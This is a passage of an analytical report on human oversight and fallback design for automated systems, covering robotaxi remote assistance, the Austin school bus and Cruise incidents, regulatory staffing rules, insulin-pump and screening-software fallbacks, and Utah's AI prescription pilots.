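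Waymo sends each request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of request. Agents answer within seconds on average, and Waymo says in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent replies. The letter also describes a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The car's ability to reject advice protects against some mistakes better than others. If an agent suggests a path, the software can check it against the sensor data. But if the car has sent a question because the software cannot identify what is in front of it, the software has little to check the answer against.

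### What the companies told Markey

The letters and the companies' follow-up answers show how much practice varies:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the car? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
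| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the company calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

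Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies have programmes to manage fatigue, but no federal standard sets a minimum.

About 70 Waymo agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of the agents are in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objects to both the distance and the licences. The objection to distance is weak for remote assistance, because distance adds only a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes seconds. The licence matters more, since an agent who has never driven in the US may not know its rules about school buses. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in US road rules and reserves the most complex cases for specialists in the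 US.

No company would disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and argues that the raw number of requests means little, because the cars resolve most of them without help. May Mobility says companies' figures are not comparable. These arguments do not justify withholding all figures, but they are good reasons to agree on a definition, such as the number of times per 1,000 miles that an answer from staff changed what the car did.

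Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on how often agents answer requests. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet drives about 4 million miles, or 340 miles for each hour of staff time. If every answer took 30 seconds and nobody was ever idle, the agents could answer one request every 2.8 miles. The actual rate could be far lower, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is one answer every 10 miles or one every 1,000.

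A company could lower the rate by programming its cars to send fewer questions, so a low rate would not prove that the cars are safe. The public would also need to know how often agents answer wrongly. Waymo measures this but has not published the results. In 2025 it commissioned an audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that the remote assistance programme followed the industry's best-practice guide, but this does not show how many answers are right.

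### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

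In daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, on the Waymo car's side of the road, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

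The car's first response was correct, and it would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was. Remote assistance is meant to improve on the software's decision, but here the agent's mistake led the car to break the law. Four human drivers had already broken the same law, so the mistake does not show that people on the spot would have done better.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered wrongly. The agent may have had a poor view or inferred from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading. The question was ambiguous, because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking whether any red light was flashing would have been clearer. The agent was in Michigan, so a foreign licence or a long-distance connection is an unlikely cause.

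Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on this, and it disproves any general claim that the software filters out bad answers. It is weaker evidence that a car would follow bad advice into a collision. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars refuse unsafe paths, and the road in front of this car may have been clear. But a child can run out from behind a bus after the car has started moving, which is why the law requires drivers to wait even when the road is clear.

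An invented example shows when a check like this does more harm than good. Suppose cars stop 1,000 times for what looks like a loading school bus, and in 50 of those cases the bus is merely parked. Agents review every stop and answer 2% of the questions wrongly. They release 49 of the 50 cars that had no need to wait, but they also send 19 of the other 950 past a loading bus. The total number of errors falls from 50 to 20, but 19 of those 20 are now violations that put children at risk rather than needless waits. The cars should act on a single "No" only if a needless wait is at least 0.4 times as bad as passing a loading bus.

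Waiting indefinitely would not work either, since a parked bus could block the car all day. The company could require two agents to agree before the car moves. If their errors were independent, the 19 violations would fall to about 0.4. In practice, both agents might misread the same unclear image, so the gain would be smaller. The software could also keep the car stopped while its sensors detect a flashing light or an extended stop arm, even if both agents approve passing.

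Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and NHTSA opened a query into that recall in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A software fix alone would not prevent a remote agent from giving the wrong answer.

### How many people a fleet needs

The number of agents a company needs depends on how often cars send requests and how long each answer takes:

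agents busy = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents would be busy at any moment. If the cars send their requests independently of one another, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about 5, so 40 agents would nearly always be enough.

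An event that affects the whole fleet can make many cars request help at once. If 3,000 moving cars each sent ten requests an hour, answering all 30,000 would take 250 agents. A company with 70 agents could answer only 8,400 an hour.

If every car waits for an agent's answer, the queue grows until only 840 cars are still moving. Waiting cars send no new requests, and 840 moving cars send just enough to keep all 70 agents busy. The other 2,160 cars, nearly three quarters of the fleet, stand still and block the streets, each for an average of about 15 minutes.

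The company could hire 180 more people for such days or change the software so that cars need less help. Reducing the requests from ten an hour to 2.8 would let the original 70 people handle the average workload, but with no spare capacity. Removing a request also removes a human check, so the company first has to show that the cars make those decisions well enough alone.

### The San Francisco power cut

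On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may request confirmation that it is safe to cross, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

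In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They coped well at first, but at about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its passenger service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic or other drivers, so the number caused by slow answers is probably lower. The same car could also account for several stops.

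Even a few badly placed cars caused serious problems for the emergency services. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency crews. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

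The number of staff does not fully explain the delays. Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 dark intersections that day. Even if every crossing had happened within the same hour and needed a 30-second answer, 58 people could have handled them all. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty two months later, though they also serve other cities. The answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or cars stuck in traffic may have sent many other requests, but Waymo has not published the figures needed to find out.

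Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). The software also contributed, because it made cars wait for confirmation of something they could usually handle. Waymo told Markey in a letter that a car continues to make its own decisions while a request is pending, but its filing says that cars at dark traffic lights "wait until their requests are addressed". A waiting car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it depends on the agent to get moving again.

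More agents might not have cleared the jam quickly. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move particular cars first. An agent who handles one car's request at a time may not see which cars need to move first.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to contact an agent at each dark intersection, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is a sensible way to prepare for another power cut, because it reduces the number of requests instead of relying on agents to keep up with them.

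An earthquake would be harder to handle than the December power cut, because debris and cracked roads would cause problems that a message about traffic lights could not resolve. The connection between the cars and remote staff could also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut affected mobile phone networks. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A useful test would cut the connection to some cars and flood the operations centre with requests from the others.

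### Rules for remote staff

California updated its rules on 28 April 2026, a change the California State Assembly (2026) describes as the most significant since 2018. The rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, and the state changed both definitions to match SAE's after companies objected to its draft, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, which does not have to be American, and training for each type of request. A remote driver must have held a licence for at least three years, with a nearly clean record and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The stricter standard for drivers is reasonable because they control the car directly. But the Austin agent's one-word answer also determined whether the car moved, so the two jobs differ less in responsibility than their titles suggest.

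California sets no ratio of remote staff to cars. A company must describe how it decides the number of staff it needs, and its safety case must give the average and maximum delays on the connection between staff and cars. Without a fixed ratio, a company with better software can employ fewer people, but one that plans only for normal days could run short of staff in an emergency.

The state is more specific about emergency calls. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit have had to certify that staff will answer their emergency line within 30 seconds. They must also be able to direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of an official request. A 53-minute wait like the one in December would break the 30-second rule. A California DMV (2025) proposal also applied the training and licence requirements to commercial services.

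China regulates staffing more directly. Guidelines that its Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers, but require at least one for every three cars. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers, about 14 times as many people as Waymo has on duty. In the invented example, that is four times as many as the tenfold surge would require. Inspectors can check a ratio easily, but it isn't based on how often the cars need help, and it would not stop an officer from giving a wrong answer.

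Germany regulates the role in more detail. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for autonomous vehicles, a person who can deactivate the car's driving system and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The car must also reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. The implementing ordinance, as issued in 2022, required supervisors to have an engineering or similar technical qualification.

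The German law comes closest to meeting Sterz and colleagues' conditions of power and knowledge, because it gives the supervisor the authority and the information to decide. It would not necessarily have prevented the Austin violation, because a supervisor could still misread good data, and the requirement that the car reject dangerous manoeuvres helps only if the software detects the danger.

UN Regulation 185 mentions remote functions but defines only remote termination, a form of remote stopping. Two approval authorities could therefore expect quite different evidence about the staff who respond to cars' requests for help. The US federal government plans to issue guidance on remote assistance, but companies would not have to follow it. The guidance could still be useful if it defined what counts as an intervention and asked companies to report their remote staff's error rates and how long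 cars wait for a response when requests surge.

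## Stopping the system and reaching a safe state

The AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, and a stop button alone does not guarantee this. Cutting the power makes a circular saw safe within seconds but would not make an aircraft safe in flight. Other vehicles may still hit a driverless car after it stops. Stopping an insulin pump protects the patient from an overdose, but the patient may soon need insulin.

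Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can shut down when something breaks, and fail-operational if it has to keep working for a while. A driverless car on a motorway has to be partly fail-operational. Braking from 100 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes about 7 seconds and 96 metres, and the car has to keep steering until it stops. It therefore needs a second computer, with its own power supply and access to the steering and brakes, in case the main one fails.

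### From fault to standstill

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what a fully automated vehicle must do when it cannot continue. As originally issued, it requires the vehicle to diagnose its own faults, recognise the limits of its operational design domain and anticipate when it will leave that domain. A vehicle can plan for reaching the edge of a mapped district, but it may have little warning of fog.

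The car may keep driving after a minor fault if it can do so safely. If a fault prevents it from performing the whole driving task, or it reaches the limits of its domain, it must come to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It has three main options:

| Option | What the car still needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly to an exit or car park | Steering, brakes and enough working sensors | A second fault, or faster traffic behind |
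| Pull over | Steering, brakes and a clear view of the space beside it | Hitting somebody next to or under the car |
| Stop in its lane | Brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane | A rear-end collision, or a blocked road |

Suppose one of an autonomous car's side cameras fails on a motorway, 2 kilometres before an exit. At 60 km/h, the car would reach the exit in two minutes. If it stopped in a lane that carries 900 vehicles an hour and waited 20 minutes for recovery, about 300 drivers would have to notice it and avoid it. Continuing to the exit is probably safer, even with the reduced camera coverage. If the steering were failing, stopping in the lane would be the better choice.

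While stopping, the car must warn its passengers and other road users, for example with its hazard lights. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, though a severe failure can justify more. It must also alert any remote operator. Passengers must be able to request a stop and get out once the car has stopped.

The car may move off again only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. An operator can also request that a stationary car move slowly to a better place nearby, at up to 6 km/h. Allowing a restart on self-checks alone is the weak point in these conditions. The checks may detect a broken camera, but software that has misinterpreted its surroundings may also misjudge whether it is safe to move.

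### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

The final stopped state is usually called the minimal risk condition. Despite the name, the definitions do not require it to be the safest possible state. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway could meet the definition.

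According to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020), an earlier UN working group chose "minimal risk manoeuvre" over "minimum risk manoeuvre" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best solution available. The 2026 rules use "mitigated risk condition" instead. In May 2026, the drafters proposed replacing a remaining "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", though GlobalAutoRegs records no reason for the proposal. The new term is more accurate because it means only that the car has reduced the risk.

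Proposed guidance from UNECE describes a car that has stopped fully and applied its parking brake. It lists the lane, the shoulder, a place beyond the motorway exit and the nearest parking spot as possible stopping places, with the choice depending on the situation and the system's abilities. That flexibility is necessary, but it makes it hard for an authority to fault a car's choice of stopping place.

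In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the draft rules required no report when a car completed its stop in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other traffic arose during the manoeuvre (GlobalAutoRegs). A robotaxi that blocked the exit of a fire station could therefore be counted as having stopped successfully. In September, the United Kingdom's list of open questions included how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what the car must do afterwards (GlobalAutoRegs).

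### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the event from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

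At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan beside it set off at a green light. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The paths the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility.

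A Nissan hit a pedestrian at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. She entered the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. The robotaxi sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

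| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit the woman, but the software registered a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It started to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and found the car already pulling over |
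| 5.8 | The software detected the wheel slip and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

Pulling over can be reasonable after a minor side impact, since it clears the road. The software chose to pull over because it had misclassified the collision. It had tracked the woman only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, and its laser sensors had a limited view of the area close to the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them briefly after the collision and neither identified nor tracked them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

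Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the self-diagnosis that normally triggers a safe stop would have had no fault to detect. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone underneath the car. This is a much better test than whether the software currently detects a pedestrian, because the car would wait if a person had disappeared from view.

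Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports Cruise's statement that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, so the claim was never tested at length on public roads.

### What Cruise disclosed

By the time Cruise met regulators and journalists on 3 October, more than 100 of its staff, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging (Koopman). Cruise showed journalists a video that ended at the impact. It played or tried to play a longer video for several authorities, but connection problems interfered, and its staff "did not verbally point out" the dragging, according to the law firm's report, quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. City officials,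 however, saw the full video and discussed it.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA on 3 and 11 October also left out the dragging. Fortune (2024) reports that early communications with some regulators mentioned only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, according to the DMV, Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement at their first meeting.

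Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. That finding deserves some caution. Stanford CIS notes that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. The investigators also interviewed only available employees and contractors, so they did not hear the regulators' account first-hand. The report still documents serious omissions, whatever the motive for them.

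A more specific reporting form might have made those omissions harder. Consumer Reports wants US crash reports to include whether the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether remote staff were involved. A compulsory question about the manoeuvre would have forced Cruise to either mention the pullover or answer falsely.

### Staying put and getting out of the way

After a collision, the EU's 2022 text requires the car to stop and then aim for a minimal risk condition. The draft UN rules were stricter and called for "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that these agents may take a long time to arrive in some places. In San Francisco, emergency crews arrived within about eight minutes and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. Blocking traffic for eight minutes would have done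 far less harm than dragging her did. But a car stopped for an hour in the lane of an unlit rural road could cause another crash, so there is a case for letting remote staff authorise a short move once they have established that nobody is under or beside the car.

Staying still can also be the wrong response. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. The agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called for meetings with the companies by the end of the month.

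The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that in June an officer had to move a Waymo car that was blocking the route to a gas explosion at an apartment building. NHTSA's letter to the companies specified no penalties for failing to act, though the agency said it would continue to use its enforcement powers. The letter also gave no incident counts or mileage, so it is evidence that the problem recurs but does not show how common it is or which company performs worst.

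The risk from a stationary car depends on who needs the road, as it did when cars stalled during San Francisco's power cut. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise for earlier blockages may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over quickly. If so, an attempt to prevent blockages contributed to a car moving when it should have stayed still. Always staying put or always clearing the road will be wrong in some situations, so the software has to distinguish a collision from an approaching ambulance.

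Someone at the scene also needs a way to move the car when the software cannot. One possible design comes from the EU's 2022 rules, which allow a person to drive a stopped vehicle at up to 6 km/h, including by remote control from outside the vehicle within 10 metres. At that speed, a firefighter could move the car 50 metres in 30 seconds. The control would need protection against misuse, and the fire service would need access and training before an emergency.

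### When an insulin system loses its sensor

An automated insulin-delivery system has a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every few minutes, a pump that delivers insulin, and an algorithm that adjusts the dose. People with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin, use it day and night. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, and too little can within hours cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

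If the sensor signal disappears, the algorithm can no longer calculate a dose. Stopping the insulin pump for long would be dangerous, so the system typically waits, often for about 20 minutes, and then reverts to an hourly rate that the patient and her clinician programmed in advance. This preset rate keeps some insulin flowing, but it cannot respond to changes in her glucose.

Suppose the patient's preset rate is 0.8 units an hour and each unit lowers her glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre. At 2 a.m. her glucose is falling, so the algorithm has paused delivery. Then the signal fails and the pump returns to its preset rate. Over the next two hours it delivers 1.6 units, which will eventually leave her glucose 80 milligrams per decilitre lower than if the pause had continued. If her glucose was 110 when the signal failed, that difference could be dangerous.

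Giving too little insulin is usually less urgent than giving too much. If an infection raised a patient's needs to 1.6 units an hour, two hours at a preset rate of 0.8 units an hour would leave her 1.6 units short and raise her glucose by about 80 mg/dL. Some systems therefore use the lower of the preset rate and a rate based on the patient's recent needs. That is sensible for a short gap, but over many hours too little insulin also becomes dangerous.

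When an automated insulin pump falls back to a preset rate, safety also depends on the patient. An alarm has to wake her if she is asleep, and she needs a finger-prick meter, sugar, a spare sensor and the skill to work out a dose. If the pump itself has failed, she needs an insulin pen. A small child needs a parent or school nurse with the same equipment and skills. The preset rate must be current, because a teenager who has relied on the algorithm for three years may still have a rate set for a much smaller body.

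### When a hospital returns to manual reading

A hospital can switch off screening software without immediately endangering patients, but its staff then have to do the software's work. In a breast-screening programme that uses the MASAI method, one radiologist reads most mammograms and two read the riskiest tenth. If the programme screens 500 women a day, it needs 550 readings. Without the software, two radiologists must read every mammogram, which takes 1,000 readings a day. If the programme's radiologists can manage 600, they can cover the work only while the software is running.

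The department can then finish only 300 women's mammograms a day, so a five-day outage leaves 1,000 women waiting. Once the software returns, their mammograms need 1,100 readings. The department has spare capacity for 50 readings a day, so clearing the backlog takes 22 working days. The hospital could avoid the delay by having only one radiologist read each mammogram, but that would remove both the software and the second reader. For routine screening, a few weeks' wait is probably the lesser harm, provided women with symptoms go first.

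Software that moves suspected strokes to the front of the radiologist's queue saves minutes that affect how much of the brain survives. If it fails, emergency doctors need to know at once so that they can telephone the radiologist about urgent scans. A primary care clinic that uses autonomous software to screen for diabetic eye disease may have nobody who can read the photographs. If that software fails, the clinic can send the photographs to an outside reader or refer the patients, but it needs an agreement with somebody who has the capacity to take them. Clinicians who use AI every day may also lose skill, so their manual work may not be as good as it was before.

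Switching off a faulty system can do more harm than leaving it on. In MASAI, screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. If a fault lowered the rate with AI to 77% without raising false alarms, screening with AI would still find more cancers than screening without it. But a hospital rarely knows the size of a fault on the first day, and some faults, such as attaching results to the wrong patients, justify stopping at once. If the errors come from one type of scanner, the hospital can switch the software off only for those images.

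Stopping the software does not correct results it has already issued. The hospital needs to know which version analyzed each scan and when the fault began, so that radiologists can reread the affected images. If the fault began 10 working days earlier, they would have up to 5,000 mammograms to reread on top of the backlog.

### Designing and testing the fallback

Stopping a system should usually require less authority than restarting it. A passenger who sees smoke should be able to request a stop without permission, but the car should choose where to stop, since the passenger may press the button on a level crossing. A radiologist can disregard one result on her own authority, but the hospital needs to name someone who can switch the software off for the whole department, including at night and at weekends. Restarting should require evidence that the cause of the stop is gone, preferably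 checked by someone who was not under pressure to resume service.

Designers have to consider two time limits: how long a faulty system can run before it causes serious harm, and how long people can manage without it. A car with failing brakes may cause serious harm within a few seconds. For screening software, both limits may be days. People can manage without an insulin pump for only hours, so it needs an automatic fallback as well as an alarm. If the person in charge cannot respond before a faulty system causes serious harm, the system has to begin the fallback itself.

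That person also needs the right information. Cruise's car quickly sent its remote staff a three-second video of the collision, and later a 14-second one, but neither showed the dragging. The staff could see and hear events through the live connection, yet Cruise's incident team at first classed the collision as minor. A better alert would have included the car's movements after the impact and the pedestrian's last known position. For the insulin patient, a better alert than "signal lost" would include her last glucose reading, whether her glucose was rising or falling, and how much insulin was still active in her body.

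Developers should test fallbacks under the conditions that trigger them, including several problems at once. To test for the Cruise failure, they would knock a dummy under the car, hide it from the main sensors and check that the car stays still. As with takeover tests, ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 independent trials without an unsafe movement. Developers should also count needless stops, because a car that stops for harmless objects such as plastic bags also creates hazards. The United Kingdom has suggested that future UN requirements might cover what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive (GlobalAutoRegs).

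People also need practice. Cruise had a written plan for responding to crashes, but staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive", and a bystander called the emergency services. A hospital can find such weaknesses by running a session without its software and measuring how many scans the radiologists finish, how many known cancers they find and how long urgent cases wait. An insulin user can practise calculating doses with her clinician and check that the preset rate, the spare sensor and the pen are ready to use.

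## Widening, updating and withdrawing permission after approval

A regulator can decide how much a system may do and can stop a whole fleet, whereas an operator can stop one faulty car. The regulator first grants limited permission, then repeatedly reviews the results and widens, changes or withdraws that permission. These reviews are needed because trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare harms, and because the software and the conditions it works in change after approval.

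### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health launched a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot is open only to adults and covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

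Utah has not approved the product in the way the FDA approves a medical device. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. The company must follow a safety protocol with three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes:

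| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least 4 weeks) | The first 100 | Two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 (at least 8 weeks) | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

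To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Fixing these targets in advance is sensible because a company that already has customers would be tempted to explain away a poor result. All parties must sign any change to the protocol, so the state cannot impose a stricter one on its own, but it can refuse to approve the next stage.

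### What 100 or 500 patients can show

The formula for failure-free miles also applies to patients. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If 500 patients have none, it is below about 0.6%. At 0.6%, 600 patients in a service treating 100,000 would still have a serious adverse event.

These limits apply only to serious adverse events, none of which may occur in the pilot. The pilot allows other errors, since physicians may disagree with the AI in 5 of the first 100 cases. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 89% to 98%.

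The first stage gives little direct evidence about harm from the AI, because two physicians check each prescription before it can hurt anybody. If they stopped a dangerous one, the case would count only as a disagreement, not as an adverse event. Patients first receive unchecked prescriptions in the second stage. If the limit of 500 includes the original 100, only 400 patients receive them, and the bound is 0.75%.

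Some harms are too rare to appear in either group. Benzoyl peroxide, a common acne treatment, very occasionally causes a severe allergic reaction. If this happened to 1 patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of no cases among 500 patients. Some patients treated by human doctors would also have the reaction, so a single case would not show that the AI had made a mistake. The pilot would need a comparison group to show whether the AI causes more of these reactions than doctors do.

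The pilot could finish its second stage without testing whether the AI misses early skin cancers that look like pimples. If 1 in 1,000 people who use the app has such a cancer, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients does. The company could test this sooner by giving the software archived photographs of skin cancers, much as a hospital can plant errors to test its radiologists.

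In the third stage, the sample becomes the main check on errors that nobody has noticed. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is dangerously wrong, a 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months of the pilot. Over those nine months, the sample has a 39% chance of missing all nine dangerous prescriptions. Reviewing cases with side effects helps only if patients report them, and reviewing escalations cannot reveal a case that the AI should have escalated but didn't. The physicians would find more errors for the same effort if they also reviewed a larger share of the doubtful cases, such as patients with blurred photographs or an unusual spot.

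### The earlier pilot on renewals

By January 2026, Utah had allowed the company Doctronic to automate prescription renewals. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The AI can renew 191 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has prescribed them before. The list includes psychiatric drugs and birth control but no injectables or controlled substances.

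A renewal is easier than a first prescription in that a clinician has already made the diagnosis. But many of the drugs are more dangerous than an acne cream, and the patient's condition may have changed since the original prescription.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Agreement rose to 97% when approval by either physician was counted.

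The higher figure favors the AI. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would accept about 655 and question 65, and the second would accept about 43 of those 65. Because the second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, a second opinion could only raise the score. If two physicians reviewed every recommendation and each independently questioned 9%, both would accept only about 83%. The acne pilot has two physicians review each of the first 100 prescriptions, which avoids this bias if the company reports both opinions. The choice of measure could also decide whether a company moves to the next stage. By the acne pilot's standard of 95%, Doctronic would fail with the lower figure and pass with the higher one.

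Agreement also doesn't prove that a renewal was right, because the physicians judged it on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the AI and the physician could agree on the same unsafe renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's usual provider. It compared the advantages of access with the information clinicians routinely use to renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the AI is as safe as current practice, but a reviewer with the full record would measure the AI's errors more accurately.

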